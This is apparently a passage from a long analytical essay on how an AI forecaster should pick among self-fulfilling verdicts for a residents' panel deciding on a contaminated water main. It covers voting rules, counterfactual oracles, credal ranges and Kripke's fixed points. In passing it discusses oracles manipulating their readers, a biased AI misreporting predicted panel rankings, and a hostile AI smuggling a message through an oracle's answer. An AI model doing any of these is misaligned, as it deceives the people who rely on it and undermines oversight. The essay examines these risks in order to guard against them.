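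2. Each theory gives an answer in every case, and small changes in the values it works from change its answer only slightly.
3. When the level below leaves a range of values, every theory chooses a value strictly inside that range.

Suppose a resident thinks that shutting the main is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. She gives equal weight to two theories of how to value the option. The first takes the average, which is 0.5, and the second takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case, which is 0.25. She is unsure which theory is right, so she applies both to those two values and gets 0.375 and 0.3125. Another round gives about 0.344 and 0.328, and if she continues, both values converge to one third.

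Much depends on the third condition. If the resident gives even 1% weight at every level to a theory that considers only the worst case, the value of an option that is 99% likely to be worth 1 falls below a half by the 69th level and then approaches zero. If she also gives weight to a theory that considers only the best case, the range never narrows.

The theorem would help with the water panel only if residents moved inward in response to forecasts, as these theories do under disagreement. Near 0.6, deferential residents do the opposite, and each correction moves the forecast further from 0.6. The theorem also takes the resident's initial beliefs as given. A resident who heard 0.1 and one who heard 0.9 could each work through the whole regress without error and reach different rankings, because they started with different beliefs.

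### Rules that choose themselves

Perhaps the company should stop asking about particular verdicts and look for a ranking procedure that the residents would keep if they used it to choose among procedures. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, studied voting rules with this property. Koray assumes that people judge a rule by the option it would choose. A rule is universally self-selective if it chooses itself from every finite set of rules that includes it.

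Koray considered rules that are neutral, meaning the names of the options make no difference, and unanimous, meaning an option everyone ranks first always wins. He proved that such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, that is, one person's favourite always wins. The result covers every combination of strict preferences over any finite number of options. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) shows that it still holds if the rule has to beat only one rival at a time, as in most referendums on electoral reform.

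Allowing lotteries gives a less grim answer. Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules*, proves that if a rule treats voters and options equally, never chooses an option that everyone thinks is worse than another, and never penalises an option for gaining support, then it preserves itself only if it is random dictatorship. That rule draws one voter at random and does what they want. His example has four voters and three options, which could be responses to contamination:

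| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shut | Ask | Flush |
| B | Ask | Flush | Shut |
| C | Flush | Shut | Ask |
| D | Ask | Shut | Flush |

Under plurality voting, asking the engineer wins with two first choices. But if the residents use plurality to decide whether to replace plurality with a rule that would shut the main, A and C vote for the replacement because they prefer shutting to asking, and it has at least an even chance of winning. Random dictatorship survives the same test. Each resident would most like to be the dictator, so drawing one of them to choose the rule gives the same odds as drawing one to choose the response: a half for asking, a quarter for shutting and a quarter for flushing. But few residents would want a random draw to decide what happens to a contaminated main.

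The impossibility matters less when the panel has only two verdicts to rank. With eleven voters and no ties, one verdict has a majority, and that majority prefers majority rule to any rival that would choose the other verdict. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves more generally that when one option beats every other in head-to-head votes, the rule that chooses it is the only unanimous and neutral rule that treats voters equally and selects itself. It also reports that others have avoided Koray's result by restricting which preferences people may have or which rival rules they may consider. A panel that ranks many possible texts might have no text that beats every other head-to-head.

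Even if majority rule selects itself, it may not settle which verdict the AI should announce. Koray's theorem assumes that people's preferences stay the same while they compare rules, but the water panel's preferences change with the forecast. When the panel that heard 0.1 and the panel that heard 0.9 each prefer their own verdict, majority rule would select itself on both panels and still choose a different verdict on each.

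*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) sets a weaker requirement for a rule. Each rule sets the number of votes needed to change the status quo, and it is self-stable if no alternative rule has enough support to replace it under the rule itself. Each voter has some probability of wanting change on a future question. If that probability is the same for everyone and the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable rule, even if everyone is 99% likely to oppose change. A voter who is just like the others is more likely to be on the larger side of any split, so she wants that side to win.

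When voters differ in how likely they are to want change, there may be no self-stable rule, or there may be several. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters, whose probabilities of wanting change are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16, in which every rule loses to another. In a group of sixteen, where five voters have a 1% chance of wanting change and eleven have a 99% chance, rules that require 6, 12, 13 or 14 votes are all self-stable. Barbera and Jackson do not model how a society would end up with one of these rules and not another.

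They do prove that a society can always find a self-stable pair of rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the first. Majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change it, always works. The company could borrow this idea and let a panel overturn the AI's choice of verdict only if enough residents prefer the other one. For the three sets of rankings above, the verdicts that would survive are:

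| Votes needed to overturn | All panels prefer 0.9 | Each prefers its own | Each prefers the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

Raising the threshold guarantees that some verdict survives, but it does so by making it harder to object to whatever the AI announced. With a threshold of twelve votes, the ranking never eliminates either verdict. When each panel prefers the other's verdict, a threshold of nine happens to leave only 0.9, so whoever set the threshold would have chosen the verdict.

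Barbera and Jackson's theorem doesn't apply directly, since it assumes voters' probabilities are fixed in advance and unaffected by announcements. Their point about timing applies better. Once voters know which option they want, each side supports whichever voting rule favours it, so a vote on the rule can't change the outcome. The company should therefore ask residents to choose a ranking procedure before they know what they think about the main.

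### When all the panels agree

The best reply in defense of the ranking rule is that it is most informative in its easiest case, when all the panels agree. If residents who heard a forecast of 0.1, residents who heard 0.9 and residents who heard none all rank the same verdict first, the forecast can't explain their agreement, because it would have pushed the panels apart. The strongest support for that verdict comes from the panel that heard the opposite forecast.

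A simple model gives a rough idea of how strong this evidence is and how often the company could expect to get it. Suppose that one of the two verdicts fits the residents' values better, and that a panel judging on the merits ranks it first four times in five. Each panel that heard a forecast has some chance of preferring the verdict it heard just because it was forecast. Otherwise it judges on the merits, as the panel that heard no forecast always does.

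| Chance of simply following the forecast | All three panels agree | Agreed verdict is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 98% |
| 30% | 40% | 97% |
| 60% | 25% | 96% |
| 90% | 7% | 94% |

When residents usually follow the forecast, agreement is still strong evidence, but it becomes rare. A deliberation has several self-consistent verdicts only if forecasts strongly influence the residents over some range. So the company would need the ranking most on the questions where agreement is least likely, unless residents rank more independently than they vote.

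The model also assumes that the panels make mistakes independently. Three simulated panels built from the same language model would share many of its biases, so they could agree on the worse verdict far more often than the table suggests. Real panels of different people would be better evidence, but they would need 36 residents and a year for each question.

In practice, the AI would predict all three rankings and the company could check only one, by asking the residents who heard the announced forecast. An AI biased toward a yes could claim that the other two panels would agree. The company could guard against this by convening all three panels for a random sample of less urgent questions and comparing their rankings with the AI's predictions.

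## Reporting a range or a blind verdict instead of choosing

Each rule so far selects one self-consistent verdict, and each lets whoever sets the measure, the starting point or the voting threshold have some influence over the result. Instead of selecting one, the AI could report the blind verdict, which is a single number even when there are several self-consistent verdicts. It could also report a range of probabilities wide enough to allow for the effect of its own announcement.

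### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read its answer. The reward is

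R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. Only hidden answers earn anything, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. That value doesn't depend on o, so the answer can't fulfil itself. The oracle also gains nothing by writing an answer that manipulates its readers, because its reward is already fixed when they see it.

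The water company could pick one in a thousand of the AI's questions at random, put each to a real panel that doesn't hear the AI's forecast, and score the AI only on those panels' votes. The AI would then report the blind verdict of 0.55 for the deferential panel. Shutting the main would be worth 3 × 0.55 − 2 = −0.35, so the AI would ask the duty engineer.

The fourth oracle in the simulation described earlier worked this way. On a random tenth of its turns, an erasure replaced its forecast with 0, and it learned only from those turns. Its forecast soon settled at 1, the average outcome after a forecast of 0, and its loss on the erased turns fell to zero. The planted answer that earned a perfect score by cheating gave it no advantage, because on an erased turn that answer never reached the world. When its forecast of 1 was not erased, however, the outcome averaged 2.

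Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network learned to predict 6, and the company earned 7.8 when that forecast was published. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.

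The method works only if the company really settles the erased questions and never puts one to a second AI. If the first AI expected a second AI to be asked, its best answer would be a forecast of residents who had heard the second AI's forecast, and the loop would return. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world where the system plans its answer. The company would then not have to hide any real answers, but it would have no blind panels to check the AI against. Rubi and Johannes warn that when nobody can verify a counterfactual, training may favour a version of it that is easier to predict but less accurate.

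### Does it matter that the blind verdict doesn't come true?

Heitzig objects that the blind answer describes a world that does not occur once someone reads the answer. *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, concedes that a counterfactual answer may not mean anything real to its readers, because it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

This is a serious problem when forecasting the company's profits, because an investor wants to know what the company will earn, and 6 is the wrong answer if it will earn 7.8. But the water company wants to know what the residents would conclude after a year of study, and in almost every case nobody convenes them, so there is no actual verdict that the forecast of 0.55 could get wrong.

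*Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes a method of supervision that relies on answers of this kind. Whenever an autonomous system needs a person's judgement, it tosses a coin with, say, a 0.001% chance of heads. On heads, the system consults the person, and on tails, it predicts what the person would have said and acts as though they had said it. The person's reply can come long after the decision, so a large group or even a whole democracy could take the person's place. At 0.001%, the water company would convene a panel for one in every 100,000 questions on average. A reader of *Contest* similarly suggested having the oracle predict what a committee would recommend and then do it.

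Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, defend counterfactual forecasts for public decisions more generally. In one of their examples, a model learns that pneumonia patients with asthma seldom die, because hospitals have always sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors who used that forecast to decide whom to admit would send these patients home. A doctor needs to know what would happen to the patient under each choice. Zezulka and Genin also reject forecasts chosen to be self-fulfilling and forecasts chosen for their good consequences. They think a forecast chosen for its consequences can't help people settle disagreements about goals, because choosing it already favors some goals over others.

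Their argument only partly supports the blind verdict, because their counterfactuals concern different treatments, while the blind verdict concerns what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Residents who want to know how the AI affects them may learn more from the whole reaction curve than from its starting point.

Heitzig's objection regains some force if the residents later read what the AI expected of them and the company cares whether they still agree. The blind verdict does well on this test with the deferential panel, where residents who heard 0.55 would agree with probability 0.542. On the wary panel, they would agree with probability only 0.47. A panel that never hears the forecast also deliberates with less information. The company could avoid most of that loss by giving the residents the AI's evidence and arguments and withholding only the number. The number is weak evidence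 about the merits when three different numbers would have been accurate.

A harder problem is that the residents may guess the forecast. If they correctly guess that the AI expects p, they agree with probability g(p) even on an erased question, and the AI again has three self-consistent forecasts to choose from.

### What counts as blind

Whoever specifies the blind world also influences the answer. In the simulation, the designer replaced an erased forecast with 0, which led to an answer of 1. Had the replacement been −2 or 4, the oracle would have learned to output −2 or 4.

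Rubi and Johannes compare several ways to specify a world without the oracle's influence:

- People have an oracle but never see this answer. They will probably want to ask again, perhaps in different words.
- The oracle doesn't exist. People in that world have a reason to build one and ask it.
- Nobody can build an oracle. This removes the loop, but the world may be too different from ours for its answers to be useful, and nobody knows how to train for it.
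- A simpler predictor with fixed answers takes the oracle's place, as in the substitution described earlier.

For the water panel, the choice of definition could decide what happens to the main. Suppose residents who know that the AI's forecast is being withheld would agree with probability 0.55, while residents who have never heard of the AI would agree with probability 0.68. The company would then ask the engineer under the first definition and shut the main under the second.

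Other predictors can reintroduce the loop. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies, each with a counterfactual oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but accounts for people reading the other's forecast, so the only stable pairs of forecasts are self-consistent. If two such AIs forecast the deferential panel as p₁ and p₂, the first reports g(p₂) and the second reports g(p₁). They agree only at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The companies could avoid this by hiding both AIs' answers on the same questions, but they would have to coordinate, and they may be competitors.

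Readers of *Contest* discussed another risk of long answers. A counterfactual oracle reports what people would write in a world without its answer. If a hostile AI arose in that world, it could write the text itself, and the oracle would copy it into ours. Such a message would fit easily in a rule several pages long but hardly at all in a single probability. One commenter suggested using only oracles that look a short way ahead and never letting their periods overlap, so that a message could not pass back from one oracle to the next. The same commenter later decided it would be enough to stop using oracles after each erasure for the length of time the erased forecast looked ahead.

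### Heitzig's range

Heitzig wants the residents to hear the AI's answer but doesn't want the AI to choose it. His AI reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single one, and a rule fixed in advance determines the set.

Let f(C) be the probability that the residents say yes after hearing the set C. If C contains only the forecast p, then f(C) is g(p). If C is empty, the AI has said nothing, and f(C) is the blind verdict a.

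The simplest test of such an answer is whether f(C) lies inside C. This is too weak, since the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes. Heitzig therefore asks for more. He defines

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

F(C) is the set of all reactions the residents would have to announcements of subsets of C, including the empty set and C itself. C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C, meaning that every such reaction is in C and every member of C is a reaction to some subset of C.

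Every strongly self-consistent set contains the blind verdict, because the empty set is a subset of every set. So the forecast 0.1 alone fails on the deferential panel, since F would return both 0.1 and 0.55. If the residents ignored forecasts, every reaction would be 0.55, and the only strongly self-consistent set would contain just 0.55.

Such a set always exists, whatever f looks like. The reason is that F can only grow when C grows, since every part of a smaller set is also a part of a larger one. A theorem of Knaster and Tarski then guarantees a smallest solution, and the proof is short:

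1. Call a set closed under reactions if F(C) is contained in C. The set of all probabilities is one example.
2. Let L be everything that all such sets have in common. For each of them, F(L) is contained in F(C), and so in C. Therefore F(L) is contained in L.
3. Applying F to both sides shows that F(L) is itself closed under reactions. L is contained in every such set, so L is contained in F(L).
4. Each contains the other, so F(L) = L, and no strongly self-consistent set is smaller.

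Unlike the economists' fixed-point theorems, this doesn't require the residents' reactions to be continuous. The panel with a sharp rule at 0.5 has no self-consistent forecast, but it still has a strongly self-consistent set.

To compute the smallest set, the AI starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly. The first round gives the blind verdict alone, and the second adds the reaction to it. The third adds the reaction to the second number and the reaction to hearing both numbers together. The list can grow to as many as 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 numbers in rounds two to five. If f is continuous and the AI includes the values that the list approaches, the process converges to the smallest set after infinitely many rounds. Rounding the answers outwards, for instance to two decimal places, makes it stop after finitely many.

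Heitzig applies this to the startup founder, whose self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. He assumes that she reacts to the middle of the announced range, and that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance of success towards 0.4, the same as her chance if she hears nothing. The process starts at 0.4, and the next forecast is about 0.31. Hearing both numbers gives her a chance of about 0.27. The final set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points above that. It includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because the starting value of 0.4 lies below the boundary at 0.8.

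Heitzig finds this awkward, so he also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the blind verdict and every self-consistent forecast. For the founder, this set is the range from 0.10 to 0.90. If she hears that range, her chance of success is about 0.41, almost the same as if she had heard nothing.

### The water panel's range

Scattered points would be hard to explain to twelve residents, so Heitzig also restricts the answer to intervals. He then needs a no-overshoot condition, which says that announcing a range never produces a reaction outside the span of reactions to the single forecasts in it. If g also rises continuously, F takes a simple form on an interval from l to u:

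F([l, u]) = [min(a, g(l)), max(a, g(u))]

For the deferential panel, the AI starts from the blind verdict of 0.55. The panel's reaction to that forecast is 0.542, so the interval becomes [0.542, 0.55]. The lower end then follows the same path as repeated forecasting, down to 0.10, while the upper end stays at 0.55, so the least answer is [0.10, 0.55]. An AI that rounds outwards to whole percentage points reaches it in 17 steps. The even-handed answer is [0.10, 0.90].

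If the blind verdict were 0.65 instead, the upper end would rise to 0.90 and the lower end would stay at 0.65. The least answer would become [0.65, 0.90], and the even-handed answer would still be [0.10, 0.90].

Heitzig's test rules out a range that designers might prefer, the one from the blind verdict of 0.55 to the nearest stable verdict, which is 0.9 rather than 0.1. Residents who heard only the lower end of this range would agree with probability 0.542, which is outside it.

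The least answer has two advantages over the rules for picking a single verdict. It doesn't depend on the scale, because converting probabilities to odds only converts the ends of the range. It also doesn't depend on which way the question is worded. If the company asks whether the AI must wake the engineer first, the answer becomes [0.45, 0.90], which is equivalent to [0.10, 0.55] for the original question. An operator could get around a rule that always starts from 1 by reversing the question, but would gain nothing by doing so here.

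The no-overshoot condition may well fail. Suppose the residents take any range more than 40 points wide as a sign that the AI doesn't know what it is doing, and then agree with probability only 0.05. The range [0.10, 0.55] is 45 points wide, so announcing it would lead to a probability of agreement outside the range, and the least answer becomes [0.05, 0.55]. The construction still works, but the AI now needs to know how the residents react to ranges as well as to single forecasts. With forecasts in whole percentage points, there are 101 single forecasts and 5,151 ranges. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate these reactions when the AI can observe an outcome only for the answer it announces.

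A range can also obscure a good forecast. The wary panel has exactly one self-consistent forecast, 0.5. The formula above doesn't apply because the panel's reactions fall as the forecast rises, but the same process stops almost immediately, at [0.47, 0.55]. The residents would learn less from that range than from 0.5, which would have come true.

### Is any choice left?

Heitzig presents the construction as a way to take the choice away from the predictor. He suggests using it for the tie-breaking step that Bengio and colleagues leave to audited criteria, and notes that their design releases a single output while his reports a set.

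The predictor has no choice left if everyone agrees on f, a and the rule. But three ranges, [0.10, 0.55], [0.10, 0.60] and [0.10, 0.90], pass the test on the deferential panel, so there are now several self-consistent ranges instead of several self-consistent forecasts. Choosing the smallest range is easier to defend than choosing the lowest verdict, because it doesn't favour no over yes. Still, Heitzig calls the choice between the least and the even-handed answer "a real modelling decision", and designers have to make it.

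They also have to choose which sets the AI may report, because the smallest answer depends on that choice even when the panel's reactions stay the same. Suppose the residents react to the highest number they hear. If the AI may report any set, the smallest answer is the list 0.55, 0.542, 0.533 and so on, which approaches 0.1 but never includes it. If the AI must include the values that a list approaches, the answer also includes 0.1. If it must report an interval, the answer is every number from 0.1 to 0.55.

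The blind verdict matters even more. With a blind verdict of 0.59 the least answer is [0.10, 0.59], and with 0.61 it is [0.61, 0.90], so a two-point difference that the company could hardly measure gives two ranges with no number in common. The even-handed answer is [0.10, 0.90] in both cases, but it depends on the AI finding every self-consistent forecast. If the AI's estimate of the curve were 1.5 points too low, the verdicts at 0.6 and 0.9 would drop off its list, and with a blind verdict of 0.55 the even-handed answer would shrink to about [0.07, 0.55].

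Announcing a range also influences the residents. Suppose they react to its middle, as the founder mostly does. With a blind verdict of 0.65, residents who hear the least answer, [0.65, 0.90], agree with probability 0.79. Residents who hear the even-handed answer, [0.10, 0.90], agree with probability 0.48. Each probability lies inside the announced range, so both answers are honest, but the choice of variant probably determines the verdict.

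### Acting on a range

The residents might be content with a range, but the AI has to either shut the main or ask, so it needs a further rule. At least three are reasonable. It could shut the main only if every probability in the range favours doing so. It could use the middle of the range. Or it could work out how the residents would react to hearing the range and use that reaction, which is a single number. The table again assumes that they react to the middle of the range.

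| Range | Whole range must favour shutting | Middle of the range | Residents' reaction to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.10, 0.55] | Ask | Ask (0.33) | Ask (0.29) |
| [0.10, 0.90] | Ask | Ask (0.50) | Ask (0.48) |
| [0.65, 0.90] | Ask | Shut (0.78) | Shut (0.79) |

The cautious rule in the first column depends on which action is the default, although it looks the most natural. If the AI had to shut the main unless the whole range favoured asking, it would ask in the first row and shut in the other two. Heitzig suggests a similar rule, in which a safety check compares the highest probability of harm in the range with a threshold, so that the AI can act, abstain or refer the question to someone else.

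If the AI asks by default, the least answer leads to the same decisions on this panel as the blind verdict alone. The least range runs from the blind verdict to the stable verdict it leads to. When the blind verdict is above two thirds, the threshold for shutting the main, the whole range is too, since even a blind verdict above 0.9 leads down only to 0.9. When the blind verdict is below two thirds, part of the range is too. The AI therefore shuts the main when the blind verdict is above two thirds and asks otherwise, so Heitzig's construction adds nothing to the counterfactual oracle for this decision.

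Using the range does change the decision if the company needs less certainty to act. Suppose shutting the main against the panel's wishes cost 1 instead of 2, so that the AI should act when the probability is above one half. An AI that used the blind verdict of 0.55 would shut the main. An AI that used the least range, [0.10, 0.55], would ask, because the residents' support would fall if they kept hearing updated forecasts. Whether that is a good reason to ask depends on whether the residents would actually hear those forecasts.

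The even-handed answer makes the AI far more cautious. On the deferential panel, that answer always includes both 0.1 and 0.9, so an AI that required the whole range to agree would never shut a main on its own, even if 85% of panels that heard no forecast would allow it. This rule gives nobody discretion over the verdict, but it also means the panel's opinion no longer affects what the AI does.

### Abstaining

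Even if the AI abstains, something still happens to the main. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the system estimates how much releasing an answer, rather than saying nothing, would raise the log-odds of harm. If the increase is above a threshold, it withholds the answer, which can trigger a safe fallback.

The comparison depends on the fallback and on which harm is counted. In the earlier example, contaminated water reaches homes in 20% of cases if the AI wakes the engineer and in 2% if it shuts the main. If waking the engineer is the fallback and contaminated water is the harm, releasing 0.9 lowers the log-odds of harm by about 2.5, so the system has no reason to abstain. If the harm is shutting a main against the residents' wishes, saying nothing carries no risk and a forecast of 0.9 carries a 10% risk, so the system abstains at any threshold.

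Silence can also influence the panel. If the residents know that the AI abstains only when its range extends both above and below two thirds, they can infer from its silence that the question is open, and some may argue harder as a result.

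## Whether any selection rule is principled

Silence has consequences too, so the water company needs some rule, and it would like one that it could defend to a resident who dislikes the result. Five tests seem reasonable:

1. The company fixes the rule before the AI sees the question.
2. The result stays the same if the company rewords the question or reports forecasts on another scale, such as odds.
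3. The rule ignores the designers' own opinions about which verdict is better.
4. The panel that hears the selected forecast would endorse the selection.
5. A small change in the panel doesn't overturn the verdict.

Heitzig distinguishes three similar properties. A rule is agency-neutral if it leaves the AI nothing to choose, value-symmetric if it favours neither high nor low probabilities, and even-handed if its answer includes every self-consistent forecast. He thinks the safety argument needs only agency-neutrality. His least range is also value-symmetric, but it isn't always even-handed.

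Fixing the rule in advance is easy, and it excludes very little. "Always announce the highest verdict" would pass that test.

### Three answers from one blind verdict

Each of the deferential panel's three self-consistent verdicts is selected by some rule that starts without a forecast. An AI that starts at the blind verdict of 0.55 and keeps correcting its forecast ends at 0.1. An AI that looks for the self-consistent verdict closest to 0.55 chooses 0.6. If the company asks a panel that heard no forecast to rank the two stable verdicts, and that panel leans towards yes as it did earlier, the panel prefers 0.9 by 7 votes to 5 and the AI chooses it.

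All three rules have sensible motives. Repeated forecasting ends at the number someone would reach if she kept asking the AI for an update. The nearest verdict departs least from what the residents would say unprompted, and the ranking lets them decide. So agreeing to start from the blind verdict does little to settle which rule to use.

Designers who favour the verdict nearest the blind one might exclude 0.6 because it is unstable, which leaves 0.9 as the nearest. Heitzig rejects this rule, partly because it switches between the stable verdicts at their midpoint, 0.5, where nothing about the residents' behaviour changes. Repeated forecasting switches at 0.6. The rule also depends on the scale. In odds, the blind verdict is 1.2 and the stable verdicts are 0.11 and 9, so the low one is nearest.

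Both versions of the nearest-verdict rule can lower the AI's forecast when the residents become more willing to let the main be shut. Suppose a report of illness makes them three points more willing to agree, whether or not they hear a forecast. The blind verdict rises to 0.58 and the self-consistent verdicts become 0.21, 0.40 and 0.99. The nearest verdict then falls from 0.6 to 0.40, and the nearest stable verdict falls from 0.9 to 0.21.

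### The rules compared

The table applies the last four tests to the deferential panel. The endorsement column uses the three earlier sets of rankings, in which every panel preferred 0.9, each panel preferred its own verdict, or each preferred the other's. It counts the sets in which the panel that heard the selected forecast would support it. A dash means those rankings don't cover the result. The last column gives the smallest change in the residents' willingness, in percentage points, that makes the result jump when applied at every forecast and to the blind verdict.

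| Rule | Result | Same under any wording or scale | Ignores designers' preferences | Endorsed | Change that causes a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated forecasting from the blind verdict | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 | +0.7 |
| Nearest self-consistent verdict | 0.6 | No | Yes | – | −1.5 |
| Nearest stable verdict | 0.9 | No | Yes | 2 of 3 | −1.5 |
| Best squared-error score | 1 | Yes | Yes | – | −0.9 |
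| Flattest reaction | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 | +1.1 |
| Longest basin | 0.1 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 | +1.6 |
| Highest self-consistent verdict | 0.9 | No | No | 2 of 3 | −1.5 |
| Least risk of contaminated water in homes | 0.9 | Yes | No | 2 of 3 | −1.5 |
| Ranking by a panel that heard no forecast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 | −1.5 |
| Fair coin between the stable verdicts | 0.1 or 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 1 or 2 of 3 | −1.5 |
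| Blind verdict | 0.55 | Yes | Yes | – | None |
| Heitzig's least range | 0.10 to 0.55 | Yes | Yes | – | +0.7 |
| Heitzig's even-handed range | 0.10 to 0.90 | Yes | Yes | – | −1.5 |

Risk dominance is missing because it depends on the residents' payoffs, which the reaction curve doesn't contain.

The tests on wording, scale and designers' preferences eliminate the only rule that selects 0.6, along with the rules that favour a yes by design. The remaining rules still lead to different decisions about the main. Repeated forecasting and the flattest reaction select 0.1, so the AI asks the duty engineer, while the ranking selects 0.9, so it shuts the main.

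No rule that always picks a stable verdict can guarantee endorsement, because each panel may prefer the other's verdict. The counts in the table therefore reflect the residents more than the rules.

### Why a jump is unavoidable

Under almost every rule in the table, the verdict jumps after a change of less than two points, which the company could hardly measure. Any rule that always returns exactly one self-consistent verdict will have this problem, however well it is designed.

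Let s be the change in willingness, so that the residents' reaction to a forecast p is g(p) + s, or 1 if that sum is larger than 1. Any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is self-consistent for only one value of s, namely s = p − g(p). For a forecast of 0.3, that value is 0.3 − 0.264 = 0.036. For a forecast of 0.77, it is about −0.015. The proof then takes four steps:

1. When s is below −0.015, the only self-consistent verdict is a low one, under 0.07. When s is above 0.036, the only one is 1. The rule must return the low verdict at one end and the high verdict at the other.
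2. Suppose the rule's verdict never jumps as s rises. On its way from 0.07 to 1 it must pass through 0.3, and after that through 0.77.
3. The rule can return 0.3 only when s is 0.036, and 0.77 only when s is −0.015. It would therefore reach 0.77 at a smaller s than 0.3.
4. Step 2 requires the opposite, so the verdict must jump somewhere.

The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it also covers rules that nobody has thought of yet. If a rule returns only stable verdicts, it jumps by at least 70 percentage points, and designers can only choose where. The jump comes at 0.7 points with repeated forecasting, 1.1 with the flattest-reaction rule, and 3.6 with a rule that always takes the lowest verdict. That last rule looks safe for this panel, but on the panel's mirror image it would jump after a change of only 1.5 points.

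Any decision between two actions has to switch somewhere, as a defender of these rules could point out. An AI that acts on the blind verdict also switches abruptly, at two thirds. Shutting the main is worth 3p − 2, which is zero at that point, so the two actions are equally good there and a small error makes almost no difference. By contrast, when the forecast jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected value of shutting the main goes from −1.7 to 0.7 in one step.

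The company can avoid the jump by giving up one of the proof's assumptions. The blind verdict never jumps, but on most panels it isn't self-consistent. The penalty that pulls forecasts towards the blind verdict gives a result that never jumps either, but if the residents became one point more willing, that result would rise from the earlier 0.4 to about 0.63. The even-handed range does jump, though by less. Its upper end drops from about 0.77 to 0.54 when the high verdict disappears.

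Another option is to choose the forecast at random with weighted odds. The chance of announcing 0.9 could rise smoothly from zero when s is −0.015 to 100% when s is 0.036, which would make it about 29% for the unchanged panel. But the residents would still hear either 0.1 or 0.9, and the company would have to tell them that a random draw decided whether the AI shut their main.

### Sentences about their own truth

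Logicians have studied a simpler case of several consistent answers for much longer. Unlike "This sentence is false," which can't consistently be true or false, "This sentence is true" can consistently be either, because calling it true makes it true and calling it false makes it false. It resembles the panel that does whatever the reflective oracle predicts.

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, imagines teaching the word "true" to someone who doesn't know it. The teacher tells her to call a sentence true exactly when she would assert the sentence itself. She can begin with sentences that don't mention truth, such as "snow is white", then call "'snow is white' is true" true, and so on. Each round gives more sentences a value and never takes one away, so eventually a round adds nothing new. Kripke calls the result the minimal fixed point. "This sentence is true" has no value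 there, because she could evaluate it only if she had already done so.

She could also begin by declaring that sentence true, and the same procedure would then lead to a different fixed point, in which it stays true. Declaring it false works just as well, so Kripke calls any choice of value arbitrary.

He also describes the largest intrinsic fixed point, which avoids arbitrary choices. A fixed point is intrinsic if it never gives a sentence a value that conflicts with its value in some other fixed point. The largest one makes "either this sentence or its negation is true" true, because some fixed points make it true and none make it false. The minimal fixed point gives that sentence no value. Fitting notes that "this sentence is true" lacks a value in both.

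So two neutral candidates remain even in this tidy case. Kripke thinks the minimal one is probably the most natural and the largest intrinsic one is of special theoretical interest, but he makes no firm recommendation. He isn't sure that any fact about ordinary language would settle the question. Heitzig similarly leaves open whether the least range or the even-handed one is the better notion of a canonical answer.

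Kripke's and Heitzig's constructions each have a smallest stopping point because Kripke's learner never withdraws a value and Heitzig's set of reactions never loses a member. An AI that keeps revising its forecast replaces the old number each time, and nothing singles out one of its stopping points as the smallest in that sense. Treating 0.1 as the smallest would only favour a verdict of no.

The water company could borrow the idea of an intrinsic value by having the AI act only when every self-consistent verdict supports the same action. For the deferential panel, the verdicts support different actions, so this rule gives no answer. A logician can leave a sentence without a value, but someone still has to deal with the contaminated main, so the company falls back on its default action.

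Kripke also shows that nobody can identify the troublesome sentences by their wording. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, normally a harmless claim. If half of Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are true and half are false, and Nixon has also said that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, then Jones's only remark about Watergate becomes paradoxical. The company likewise can't tell from a question's wording how many self-consistent verdicts the question has, because that depends on how the residents react.

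### Do careful reasoners end up in the same place?

More deliberation might remove the need for a selection rule. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reflective equilibrium leads everyone to the same view. If it does, a panel of residents with enough time might reach the same verdict whatever forecast it heard.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of reflective equilibrium. A simulated person starts with a set of accepted sentences and looks for a few principles that imply them, then revises the accepted sentences to fit the principles, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. A score combines how well the principles match the accepted sentences, how much a few principles can explain, and how much of the starting view survives.

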